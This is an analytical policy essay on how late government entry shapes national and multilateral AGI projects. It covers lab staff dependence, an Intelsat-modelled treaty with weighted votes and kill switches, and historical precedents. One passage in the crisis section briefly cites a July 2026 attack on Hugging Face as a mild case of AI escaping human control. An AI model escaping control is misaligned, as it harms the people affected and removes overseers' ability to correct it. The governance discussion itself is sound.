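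He doesn't defend that claim in the post. In March he had argued that private companies built the strongest models and that governments have a record of failing to scale up advanced software, according to a summary in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026). Officials who try to manage a laboratory themselves may well fail, but under a contract the company's managers would stay in place.

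jhallard gives a fuller account of what could go wrong. No laboratory has a reliable recipe for a frontier model, so a lot depends on what particular researchers know and on how well they work together. Many of them are already rich, and California's law lets them move to a competitor whenever they like. Money alone doesn't replace them. Meta hired researchers from rival laboratories for tens of millions of dollars each, and by early 2026 it had still not caught up with the leaders.

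In jhallard's imagined scenario, the government forces a company to retrain its model. Staff stop working late, the retraining takes twice as long as usual, and three or four essential people leave within about a month. Investors and customers then lose confidence, and the government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier. The scenario is one plausible path, meant to show the mechanisms, and its numbers are only illustrative. Most of the damage takes many months, so coercion would hurt a government that enters early more than one that enters at the very end. But a project three months from AIR-10 would need six if work slowed by half, and a competitor might finish first.

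Cowen's point about staff may stop applying some time after AIR-10, if AI systems can do the research themselves. A government with the weights and enough chips could then run a laboratory even if everyone resigned. Until then, AI would be little help to a government without a leading research team, because an AIR-10 system works by speeding up such a team, and weaker systems would leave even more of the work to people. Somebody also has to judge whether the automated research is any good, and the people best able to do that are the ones who resigned.

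Replacing the staff with AI could also remove a check on the project. Fisher argues in *Liberty by Design* that institutions often avoid breaking the law because their employees might refuse an order or tell the public, and that a fully automated institution loses this check. AI laboratories already have such employees. About 100 people at OpenAI and 856 at Google signed a letter urging their companies to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Hastings-Woodhouse's dissent channel and emergency pauses also depend on technical staff. Without those staff, a government would need another way to find out that its project had gone wrong, and it would have to build that in the same few months.

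### How far AI could advance during a two-year build

Even a government that builds its own site may find that AI has changed a great deal by the time it opens. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubles every four months. A build of 24 months then spans six doublings:

24 / 4 = 6, and 2^6 = 64

If AI could do eight-hour tasks when construction began, it could do 512-hour tasks, or about 13 weeks of full-time work, when the site opened. The length of the tasks it could do would grow 64-fold in that time, compared with 8-fold over 12 months and 512-fold over 36 months.

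The designers would therefore have to plan for a much more capable system than any they could test. If they protected the site only against the misuse and theft they worried about at the start, they might have to rebuild parts of it before anyone used it.

The factor of 64 applies to the length of the tasks AI can complete in this kind of test, usually at a success rate well below 100%. It does not mean that AI becomes 64 times more intelligent or useful, and many jobs involve things such tests leave out. The factor also depends heavily on the doubling time, and would be about 11 over two years if the doubling time were seven months. The calculation gives no date for AIR-10, because nobody knows what length of task a system must be able to complete before it makes research ten times faster.

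### What is still possible 36, 12 and 3 months before AIR-10

The table assumes that the government has made no special preparations and that a private company will otherwise reach AIR-10 on schedule.

| Form of government-led project | 36 months before | 12 months before | 3 months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Open | Possible if the companies want it and competition law doesn't delay them | Very unlikely |
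| Single private contractor | Open | Open | Possible with a willing company |
| Government laboratory | Open, mainly by taking over a developer before the decisive training run | Very unlikely | Closed |
| Nationalisation midway | Usually too early, but Congress can pass a law for it | Possible with a new law or the owners' consent | Possible on paper, if the staff stay |
| Legal compulsion | Open, with time for the courts to rule | Open, but a court may block it | The president can sign an order, but may not get the model |

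With 36 months, a government can still choose between several forms, though it can't count on having a very large new power plant by then. With 12 months, the contract is the safest choice because it needs only one agreement with one company, and the chips, weights and staff can stay where they are.

The government and the company can sign a contract within three months only if the company is willing and the contract is short. The contract would need to give the government authority to stop the remaining training, approve any later stage before it starts, and receive a copy of the weights. That could meet the strict definition of a government-led project, although the government would rely almost entirely on the company's people and security.

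Participants in the AIR-10 workshop rated a consortium as more likely than a single contractor. If a government enters in the last year, however, the single contractor is probably the more likely of the two.

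## Whether late entry helps or hinders a joint project of several states

In the last year before AIR-10, a government's safest choice is a contract with one company. A multilateral AGI project would probably use such a contract too, but the governments would first have to agree on who pays, who decides and who stops competing. A late start leaves them less time to agree, though it may make them much more willing to.

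### Why leaders might accept later what they refuse now

Few of the governments that matter want such a deal today. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) consider binding international coordination close to impossible under current conditions. They argue that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that would expose its companies' model weights and training methods. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe the two leading countries drifting apart even as the United Nations' forum on AI made progress.

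The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's note on an international AGI project, expects governments to behave very differently once they believe AGI is close. If superintelligence may soon follow AGI, a country without either has reason to fear that whoever develops superintelligence first will leave it powerless. That country would then make demands and threats that seem absurd today.

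MacAskill divides the reasons for the United States to join into carrots and sticks. The carrots are things that partners could offer:

- They could share the cost, which matters if the largest training run costs $1 trillion by the end of the decade.
- They could put American buyers first in the queue for advanced chips, or sell the best chips only to the joint project.
- Their researchers might be more willing to help build AGI if it would not leave the United States wholly dominant. Some American researchers who would hesitate to work for their own government might also prefer a joint project.

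The sticks are things that other countries could threaten, from withholding chips to war.

How much these factors matter depends on what American leaders believe about AI. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, sharing the cost is relatively important. If they think an intelligence explosion is possible, in which algorithms might, for example, become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, they will care less about money and more about the outcome. Other countries would also have more to lose, so their threats would be more credible. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders expect an explosion, but he thinks they probably won't expect one.

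Expecting an intelligence explosion could also make a president want to win alone. The Trump administration's main fear is losing the lead to China, which is already a reason to do so. MacAskill replies that his plan would require little of the United States, which would keep a majority of the votes, so even weak threats might be enough to get it to agree. That is plausible for an undecided president, but less so for one who thinks partners would slow the project down.

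A late start also helps because governments have little of their own to give up. A state that had run an AGI laboratory for five years would have staff, budgets and secrets to protect, and its officials would resist a merger. In December 2026 no Western government has such a laboratory. Companies would give up the most, since under MacAskill's plan member states would ban frontier training outside the project.

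### Which threats gain force as AGI gets closer

MacAskill argues that the threats as a group become more believable near AGI. But some take a long time to take effect. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of how a late start changes each threat.

| Threat to the United States | Why it could work | Effect of a late start |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold chips or the machines that make them | American companies depend on foreign factories and equipment | Weaker, because chips already in data centres keep running |
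| Close markets to American AI products | Developers need the revenue | Weaker, because lost sales take months to slow research |
| Build a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI" | The United States would face another competitor | Much weaker, because the rival would need years |
| Stop citizens from working on American projects | Laboratories employ many foreigners | Strong until AI can do the research itself |
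| Cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war | They could halt training within hours or days | Stronger, because they work quickly and other states are more desperate |

Economic threats are therefore most useful years before AGI, when few leaders are frightened enough to make them. In the final months, the threats that could still change the result are mostly threats of military force. Leverage then shifts from countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, to countries with strong armed forces.

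Allies would find it hard to believe a threat of violence from one another, but the threat would be dangerous if anyone did believe it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on how AGI would affect the balance of power. In it, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly thinks a rival will soon be able to disarm it might attack first, so a late start may lead to war as easily as to a treaty.

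### What a crisis can produce

A crisis could make governments willing to cooperate even if no one threatens them. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that international rules more often follow a visible failure than come from foresight alone. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states signed nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. A crisis speeds up decisions and weakens those who would normally veto them, but only until attention moves elsewhere.

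Their three main cases turned out very differently:

- In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once. Governments made the G20 their main forum for economic policy and turned an existing body into the stronger Financial Stability Board. They also agreed new capital rules for banks, known as Basel III.
- In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response, and Britain then centralised how it handles such attacks. Internationally the attack changed little, because no institution had authority over the problem or a plan for it.
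- Covid killed more than 7 million people by official counts, but it produced almost no lasting international machinery. Governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization had no power to enforce anything.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce durable rules if its cause is clear and it hurts all the major powers about equally. It also helps if people trust the relevant experts and if institutions for cooperation already exist. The quality of the response therefore depends heavily on preparation before the crisis. Countries that had no part in the 2008 negotiations had the new financial rules imposed on them.

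Three hand-picked cases can't show how often crises lead to cooperation. The successful ones also produced rules and supervisors, whereas a joint AGI project would have to build something. Frightened governments might find it easier to agree to limit or halt AI development than to set up a shared laboratory.

The approach of AGI is an uneven crisis because the leading country expects to gain from it. An AI system that escaped human control and damaged banks in America, Europe and China would fit the conditions for a joint response much better. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a mild case of escaped AI, and the response was more like the one to WannaCry than the one to the 2008 financial crisis. The United States acted mainly at home, and little followed abroad beyond the new channel for AI safety talks with China.

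### What a late start takes away

The most obvious drawback of a joint project is the time it takes to negotiate. Governments have to agree on funding, security, membership and control, then get approval at home. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A president could sign a less formal agreement alone, but partners would worry that the next president might cancel it.

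The leader also needs its partners less each month. By the last year it has already raised most of the money, installed the chips and hired the researchers, so what partners can offer is worth less. Cooperation may be easier while nobody knows who will win, since every country might then want insurance against losing. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) expect that if a private company is about to build AGI, its government will intervene anyway. The result would be a government-led project "set up in haste and without multilateral involvement".

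Late entry also gives companies more to defend. If a joint project hired one developer and banned frontier training everywhere else, the other developers would lose their main business just as it was about to become most valuable. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier. It would presumably spend far more to stop a ban on its best products. MacAskill would reduce companies' losses by letting them buy equity in the project, and the chosen developer would get larger training runs than it could afford alone, but neither offer helps a rejected company that thinks it is six months from AGI.

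Governments would also struggle to check each other's claims. A company's best model may exist only inside the company, so if American negotiators said AGI was a year away and urged others to sign quickly, foreign officials could not easily tell whether the timeline was right. Checking that a country had stopped training would be harder still. Kreps and colleagues broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI poorly. Two of them, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explain that military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI systems recognisably different from civilian ones. This distinction might make an agreement on weapons possible, but members of a joint project would still need to know whether anyone was secretly training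 a rival model.

Close allies have less of this problem because they already share intelligence, which is a reason to expect a late project to include only a few friendly countries. Such a project would leave out China, the country whose secret training its members would most want to detect.

The hardest problem is holding the leader to its promises. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that, if AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the first project could in practice become the world's government. It might automate almost the whole economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Its partners would then have no way to enforce a treaty. They don't claim this outcome is certain; it depends on how fast and how long AI improves, and how much the project can do without outside suppliers.

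James Fearon, another contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, doubts that AGI would give any country so much power. To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker would have to destroy almost every weapon at once, and it could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect its systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed partner keeps some leverage after AGI. But nuclear weapons mainly deter invasion and other threats to a country's survival, and they would do little to help a partner collect its agreed share of the profits or enforce a vote on how to use a model.

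MacAskill would therefore build the limits into the project itself. Leaders of all the founding countries could switch off its data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the members, so that the United States could not use them alone. These measures must work before AGI arrives, so a late start makes them less likely. His draft treaty is temporary, which would make it quicker to negotiate. But it postpones the permanent terms for up to five years after AGI, or until 2045 if that comes sooner, and by then the partners might have nothing left to bargain with.

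### When a joint project would be possible

A joint project needs enough time, and a pause in AI development can provide some of it:

time left + pause ≥ negotiation time + set-up time

Time left means the time until AGI when talks begin. A pause counts only if it also stops everyone else who might otherwise get there first. Governments must also want a deal, and they will probably want it more as AGI approaches. Take these purely illustrative numbers:

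- Negotiations take 12 months, which would be quick for a treaty of this importance.
- Setting up the project takes 6 months, because it uses one company's staff and existing data centres.
- Nobody pauses.
- The necessary governments become willing 24 months before AGI.

The governments then need 12 + 6 = 18 months, so to finish in time they must start talks at least 18 months before AGI. If they start more than 24 months before, at least one will refuse to sign, which leaves a period of six months in which they can start.

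If the governments become willing to make a deal only 12 months before AGI, they are already six months too late.

The United States must also remain willing to accept partners until it signs. If it stops needing them 10 months before AGI, talks that last 12 months have to start at least 22 months before AGI, and the period in which they can start shrinks from six months to two.

Nobody will know exactly how much time is left, either. Suppose leaders begin talks when they think AGI is 20 months away, but it is equally likely to be anywhere from 8 to 32 months away. The chance that they have the 18 months they need is:

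(32 − 18) / (32 − 8) = 14 / 24 ≈ 58%

If preparation had cut the required time to 10 months, the chance would be 22/24, or about 92%. Faster procedures therefore help even if leaders judge the moment well.

### A pause and a convention

Governments could agree in advance to pause frontier AI development. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal for a global convention that would begin once AI crossed a defined threshold. An expert panel would decide when this had happened, guided by AI benchmarks and by investment and economic data. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties on AI and the problems it would bring, such as new weapons and claims to resources in space. Countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal model weights.

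The threshold has to come late enough for leaders to see that an intelligence explosion may be near, but early enough that no country is far more powerful than the rest, so that other countries' threats are still credible. The convention is meant to identify this middle period by what AI can do, without anyone having to guess the date of AGI. Governments might also find it easier to agree on early than most treaties, because one that doubts AI will ever cross the threshold gives up very little by promising to pause when it does. But such a government may not keep a promise it never took seriously.

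The leading country would lose little by pausing for a month if its lead is longer than that, and other countries would then have less reason to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack its data centres. This is the reply to the main objection, that the leading country has little reason to stop when it is about to win. Delegates could also extend the pause if they needed more time.

This is a reasonable answer for a country with a year's lead, but not for one with a few weeks' lead. US officials also still have no clear legal power to stop all frontier training, although the Commerce Department could block access to two finished models in June 2026, so Congress would probably have to grant that power beforehand. If AI went from the threshold to superintelligence within weeks, delegates might arrive too late unless the pause began automatically. Forethought itself says that the convention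 could work if countries reach agreement quickly enough, but that its enforcement and technical details remain unclear.

One month is also very short compared with 12 months of negotiations. A much longer pause would need a way to ensure that everyone observed it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes such a system as an off switch. Countries would first develop the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, and could later use it for a global halt. With an off switch, they could pause for as long as the talks lasted, but they would have to build it while most of them still saw no urgent need.

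### Treaties drafted in advance

Negotiations go faster if governments start from a finished text. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an American-led amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which aimed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The draft was ready years before countries were prepared to accept it. Once they were, they adopted it fairly quickly as the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

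A useful draft has its purpose, main duties and wording settled in advance. It should come in separate parts, so that governments can use the ones that fit the crisis they face, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement as far as possible.

Several drafts on AI already exist, but most would govern or stop its development:

- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available.
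- *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* treats the creation of a single superintelligence as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, even if the country responsible never signed.
- CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from a Canadian research centre, covers the sharing of AI's benefits as well as its risks.

MacAskill's plain-English draft is an exception because it would set up an organisation to build AGI. If a crisis came tomorrow, negotiators who wanted a halt would have more draft text to work from than those who wanted a joint project.

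The strongest reason to doubt that draft treaties save much time is that writing a text is much easier than agreeing on it. Governments can postpone decisions about enforcement and the division of costs until they need the treaty, but they will then have to settle the hardest questions during a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that officials can explore those questions informally while little is at stake, and that even an unfinished text is better than none. The Kigali Amendment is probably a best case, since it changed a treaty that already had members, meetings and working rules, while an AGI project would have no such treaty to build on.

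### An early coalition of middle powers

Middle powers, here meaning advanced economies other than the United States and China, don't have to wait for the United States. MacAskill suggests that a small group of democracies form a coalition first, strike a deal with the United States and then invite others. The United States would negotiate with one partner instead of eight or ten, and the coalition's members could get better terms by bargaining together than separately.

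Middle powers that start late would have nothing obvious to bargain with. According to the Paris Peace Forum, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that middle powers could still reach the frontier by pooling data, research and some of their training, and by concentrating on promising areas where they don't need to match the leaders' scale. A newsletter post from Forethought advises them not to try, because catching up with the United States seems very hard.

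The post is more convincing if AGI may come within a few years. But a coalition can be useful without a frontier model of its own. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht recommends that middle powers find a bottleneck, a sector that stands between AI progress and its real-world effects, and build their economic and foreign policy around it. Another Chatham House paper similarly suggests that a country make itself indispensable in one part of the supply chain, such as specialised chip production.

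That kind of leverage takes years to build, and the table of threats suggests that it becomes much weaker in the final months. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that these countries still have a chance to act but that long development times make delay dangerous. A coalition is therefore useful mainly if it forms before the United States becomes interested in a joint project.

### Deterrence by several states

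A more forceful approach is for several states to announce early that they would regard certain steps as a threat to their security, which might include automating AI research outside any cooperative framework. If a country went ahead anyway, these states would respond first with trade restrictions, then with cyberattacks and sabotage, and only as a last resort with missile strikes on data centres. France and Britain are the most likely to start this, since they have nuclear weapons and less hostile relations with both the United States and China than those two have with each other.

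The purpose would be to push everyone into a joint system that a large enough minority of members could stop. An international body would gather most of the world's frontier computing power at a few closely watched sites, with remote off switches that perhaps 30% of the members, acting together, could use. No single country could shut the project down alone, and a majority could not keep a dangerous training run going if that minority wanted to stop it. This could lengthen the middle period by making the leader willing to negotiate sooner. It would also give the partners some leverage over the leader after AGI.

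The danger is a nuclear war. Supporters reply that a strike would come only after many milder steps, each giving both sides a chance to back down, and that nobody would lightly use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed country. Their argument depends on leaders reading each other correctly during a fast and confusing period, which Mueller doubts they would do. The threats could also persuade the leading state to hide its data centres or spread its training over many sites. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power for the same result, so switches at known sites would control less of the danger from AI.

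Timing is another problem. France is unlikely to make such threats until AI systems do a large part of AI research, and by then there may be little time left to negotiate. Announcing the thresholds years earlier would be safer, but few leaders would take them seriously then.

### How much preparation could gain

The next table uses the pessimistic version of the example, in which the United States becomes willing only 12 months before AGI. It assumes that a finished draft cuts negotiations from 12 months to 5, and that an early coalition makes the United States willing three months sooner.

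| Preparation | Time needed, after any pause | United States willing | Period in which talks can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 12 months before AGI | None (6 months short) |
| One-month pause | 17 months | 12 months before AGI | None (5 months short) |
| Finished draft | 11 months | 12 months before AGI | 1 month |
| Draft and pause | 10 months | 12 months before AGI | 2 months |
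| Draft, pause and coalition | 10 months | 15 months before AGI | 5 months |

Deterrence is not in the table because it could either help or hinder a joint project. It might make the United States willing sooner, or make it hurry.

With these numbers, the draft matters most and the one-month pause least. Different assumptions could reverse that order, since a six-month pause would be almost as good as the draft. But governments have to arrange the draft, the pause and the coalition in advance, and the draft and the coalition don't need American approval. The United States could enter late and still join a workable project if other countries had started early. If those countries also wait until AGI seems close, the most likely results are an American project or a private one.

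Foreign governments could still take the weaker option of buying shares in American AI companies. That requires no treaty, but like the US government's own minority stakes, it would bring some of the profits and very little control.

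## A joint project designed for quick agreement

William MacAskill's draft treaty for an AGI project takes much of its design from Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own the first global system of communications satellites. Intelsat's members signed the founding agreement two years after Congress told the government to find partners, and their first satellite was in orbit eight months later.

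### How Intelsat came about

In April 1961, Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. The United States was losing the space race but led in communications satellites. President Kennedy accepted a proposal for a global satellite system and announced it to Congress in May, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The telephone company AT&T was already planning its own system, mainly for rich countries. American officials wanted one that also reached developing countries, which they hoped to win over from the Soviet Union.

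Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962. It provided for a private company, COMSAT, to build a satellite system with other countries. Telephone companies and other carriers chose six of COMSAT's 15 directors, public shareholders chose six, and the president appointed three.

The United States passed the Act without consulting any other government. Within a month, it decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks, because it feared Soviet delays and expected poorer countries to demand one vote each. It negotiated mainly with the Europeans, who bargained as a bloc, and brought in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology.

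In February 1964 the Americans and Canadians were due to meet 22 European governments in Rome, according to the US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964). COMSAT's chairman and president took an American draft of the agreement to London, Paris, Bonn and Rome. In April, before anyone had signed the agreement, COMSAT ordered the first satellite. In June it raised about $196 million by selling shares, according to COMSAT (1978).

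The agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1964. According to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010), it had 15 signatories and took legal effect for 11 of them. It needed only two governments to enter into force, so the others could get approval at home without delaying the project.

The full text is in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Its main terms were:

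- Each member had a quota, based on its expected telephone traffic, that set its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. With costs estimated at $200 million, the American share came to $122 million.
- COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.
- Most decisions needed a simple majority. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other members.
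- Newcomers could hold at most 17% in total, so the American share could not fall below 0.83 × 61 ≈ 50.6%.

An important decision needed an extra 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so some European support was necessary. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points for some budgets, contracts and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them.

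For their money, members got satellite service, a return on their investment and free use of inventions made under the project's contracts. They could own their ground stations. When bids were equally good, contracts went to members' companies roughly in proportion to each member's quota.

Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, about two years after the agreement's target. By 1977 it had more than 100 members. A telephone call from New York to London, which had cost $12 before Early Bird, cost $5 or less.

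The 1964 terms were interim, and the members planned to have permanent ones in force by January 1970. Talks began in 1969, but the permanent agreement did not take effect until February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40% and ended COMSAT's role as manager after a transition period. A leading country with favourable interim terms has little reason to hurry, and because these terms applied until 1973, the United States kept its majority three years longer than planned.

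### How AGI differs from satellites

Intelsat is good evidence that a country can share a valuable technology even when it could build the technology alone. But the United States shared largely because it wanted a propaganda victory, which it could not have won by imposing a system on others. It also needed other countries to build or allow ground stations, whereas an American AI company can sell its models abroad over the internet without foreign governments building anything.

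Forethought describes several other differences:

- AGI would be far more valuable. This could make countries willing to accept a small share, but it also gives them more to fight over.
- AGI would matter more to armed forces, so the United States may be less willing to share it. Even Intelsat had trouble getting technical information from military satellite programmes because of American export rules.
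- The US government had developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled all the launch rockets. Private companies own almost all the chips and models that an AGI project would need.
- The United States depends on Taiwanese and Dutch companies to make advanced chips, whereas it depended on nobody for satellite technology. This gives its allies more bargaining power, but they may use it to hold out for better terms, which would slow the talks.

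The most important difference is that in 1964 everyone thought the American lead would shrink, whereas with AGI it may grow. The Europeans could accept poor interim terms because they expected better ones later, and they got them. Forethought acknowledges that if the lead grows, the United States may be less willing to give up later influence.

Intelsat also had only one large company to placate. AT&T lost its chance at a satellite monopoly, but it held about 2.9 million of COMSAT's initial 10 million shares until it sold them in 1973. An AGI project would have to satisfy several companies that already earn billions from AI.

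### What "Intelsat for AGI" would look like

MacAskill's plan, which Forethought published in January 2026, would give other countries a real say over a few important decisions and leave the rest to the United States. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the supply of chips. Taiwan does too, but MacAskill leaves it out to make China more likely to join.

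Other countries, including China, could buy a stake, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion. The project would then work as follows:

- It would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than they could otherwise manage. The larger runs are meant to give the project enough of a lead to slow down when development becomes dangerous. The project would own the finished models.
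- Members would need its permission for any training run above 10^27 operations, about 50 times the computation used for GPT-4. They would also have to accept checks that the new model was not learning to automate AI research.
- Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches for all the founders' leaders.
- Decrypting the model weights, which the project would split among the founders if the technology allows, would take the agreement of six of the nine.
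- A non-member would be "in good standing" if it verifiably kept below the training limit, unless it had permission to exceed it, and did not attack members. It would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

Investors would pay in proportion to their shares, but nobody would pay for the 10% reserved for countries in good standing. If the project needed $1 trillion, the United States would therefore owe 52/90 of it, or about $578 billion, and the other eight founders would together owe about $167 billion. Most of these governments would need their parliaments to approve the money, and approval could take longer than negotiating the treaty.

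The draft treaty settles only where the computing power goes. It leaves out the kill switches and split weights, which are meant to restrain the United States. MacAskill also doesn't specify whether one founding country could use a kill switch alone. If so, New Zealand could stop the whole project, but if several countries had to act together, the United States might have time to prevent them.

### Who could pass or block a decision

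The draft treaty gives the United States 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. It reserves 10% for countries in good standing and offers the remaining 23% to buyers. Votes are proportional to equity, and ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Ordinary decisions seem to include when to start and stop a training run, since neither is on the treaty's list of major decisions. However, all development would have to follow a safety policy that two-thirds of the votes had approved.

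Major decisions include which company to hire, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and whether to amend the treaty. They need two-thirds of the votes. If every share carries a vote, the United States needs this many more:

66.67 − 52 = 14.67 percentage points

The other eight founders have 15 points in total, so all nine founders together could narrowly pass a major decision without anyone else. If those eight had equal shares of 1.875 points and one of them refused, the remaining founders would reach only 65.1 points and would need support from buyers or countries in good standing. No decision could pass against the United States, because everyone else combined has only 48 points.

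Blocking a decision that the United States supports takes more than 33.33 points. The other founders have 15, and the buyers and countries in good standing have 33, so members of both groups would have to vote together.

But the treaty gives companies and individuals a share of the profits without voting rights. It doesn't say directly whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, but it lists influence over decisions as an extra benefit for members, which suggests that non-members' shares carry none. The table shows how this changes the American position if two-thirds means two-thirds of the votes that exist.

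| Shares that carry votes | Total votes | US share of votes | Extra votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52.0% | 14.67 |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23% for buyers | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | None |

Once 22% of the shares carry no vote, the United States has two-thirds of the votes on its own, because its 52% is exactly two-thirds of the remaining 78%. Companies could cause this by buying 22 of the 23 percentage points on offer, or only 12 if countries in good standing can't vote. It could also happen on the first day, because the project would sell the 23% in stages. If unsold shares carry no votes, the United States could choose the contractor alone before any buyer had joined.

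The result is different if a major decision needs two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares. The United States would then always need another 14.67 percentage points, and if companies held the full 23%, the other holders able to vote would have at most 25 points. The eight other founders could together block a major decision, because the United States could reach only 62% without them. The treaty refers to "vote share", which fits the first interpretation better.

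MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, a condition that the treaty text omits. The United States would then need at least five of the other eight founders, and any four could block it, no matter who had bought the remaining shares. Without this condition, a United States with two-thirds of the votes could amend the treaty to remove any of its other limits.

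Intelsat's voting rule would also solve the problem. It required a fixed number of votes on top of the largest member's, so the United States could never pass an important decision alone. If that number were 12.5, the United States would need half of the other 25 votes, even if companies held all the shares on offer.

### How long earlier joint projects took

The table compares Intelsat with three other cases. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory. The atomic merger refers to the Quebec Agreement, under which Britain joined the American bomb project.

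| Project | Proposal | Signature | First result | Proposal to signature | Signature to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | May 1961 | August 1964 | First satellite, April 1965 | 39 months | 8 months |
| CERN | December 1949 | July 1953 | First accelerator, 1957 | 43 months | About 4 years |
| UN Charter | October 1943 | June 1945 | UN comes into existence, October 1945 | 20 months | 4 months |
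| Anglo-American atomic merger | October 1941 | August 1943 | First bomb test, July 1945 | 22 months | 23 months |

None of them took less than 20 months from proposal to signature, but agreement came quickly once there was a draft. For Intelsat, the United States took 15 months to get from Kennedy's announcement to a law, and another 18 to set up COMSAT and prepare for the talks. Members then signed about six months after the planned Rome meeting.

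The UN Charter had a similar history. The San Francisco conference that completed it lasted two months, but officials had been drafting for years. *Research note on the UN Charter*, by van der Merwe and Hadshar, describes a State Department committee that met 45 times in nine months and gave Roosevelt a first draft in March 1943. By the end of that year, the American text had all the basic parts of the final Charter. The United States and Britain did most of the work, and the four main Allies agreed on an outline before the other countries met. Roosevelt and Truman also gave leading Republicans important roles so that the Senate would not reject the UN as it had the League of Nations.

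The atomic merger shows what can happen to a partner that waits. Roosevelt suggested a joint effort in October 1941, when British scientists were ahead in some of the research, but Britain responded coolly. By the summer of 1942 British officials wanted a merger, but the American project was growing fast and depended less on British help. In early 1943 the Americans stopped sharing most of their information. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed on terms that August, with Britain as the junior partner, and British scientists were working at Los Alamos by the end of the year. After the war, Congress passed a law that ended most of the cooperation.

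CERN was slower to produce anything because its members had to choose a site, recruit staff and build accelerators from nothing. The merger and Intelsat could both use an organisation and equipment that the leading country already had. A late AGI project would need the same advantage, which is why MacAskill's plan is to hire an existing company.

Voting rules can also slow an agreement. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) suggests that weighted votes make powerful countries more willing to join, but that weaker countries then risk being exploited and members may comply less. The International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, did not weight votes and failed to get the United States to join. CERN could give each member one vote because no member was nearly as dominant as the United States is in AI.

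These four cases probably make joint projects look faster than they usually are, because all of them got started. Reagan and Gorbachev backed a joint fusion project in 1985, but its members didn't sign the agreement to build the ITER reactor until 2006, and the reactor is still under construction. Governments that already have an American draft and American support might hope to sign an AGI treaty in about six months, but if they have only a proposal, 20 months would be fast.

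### A shared laboratory or a single monopoly

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" usually involve a new public laboratory that several governments fund and run together. European countries could start one without waiting for the United States, so it might be easier to agree on than MacAskill's plan. But a new government laboratory could take years to catch up with private companies, which makes it a poor choice for governments that think AGI is a year away. They could shorten the delay by renting computing power or hiring a company.

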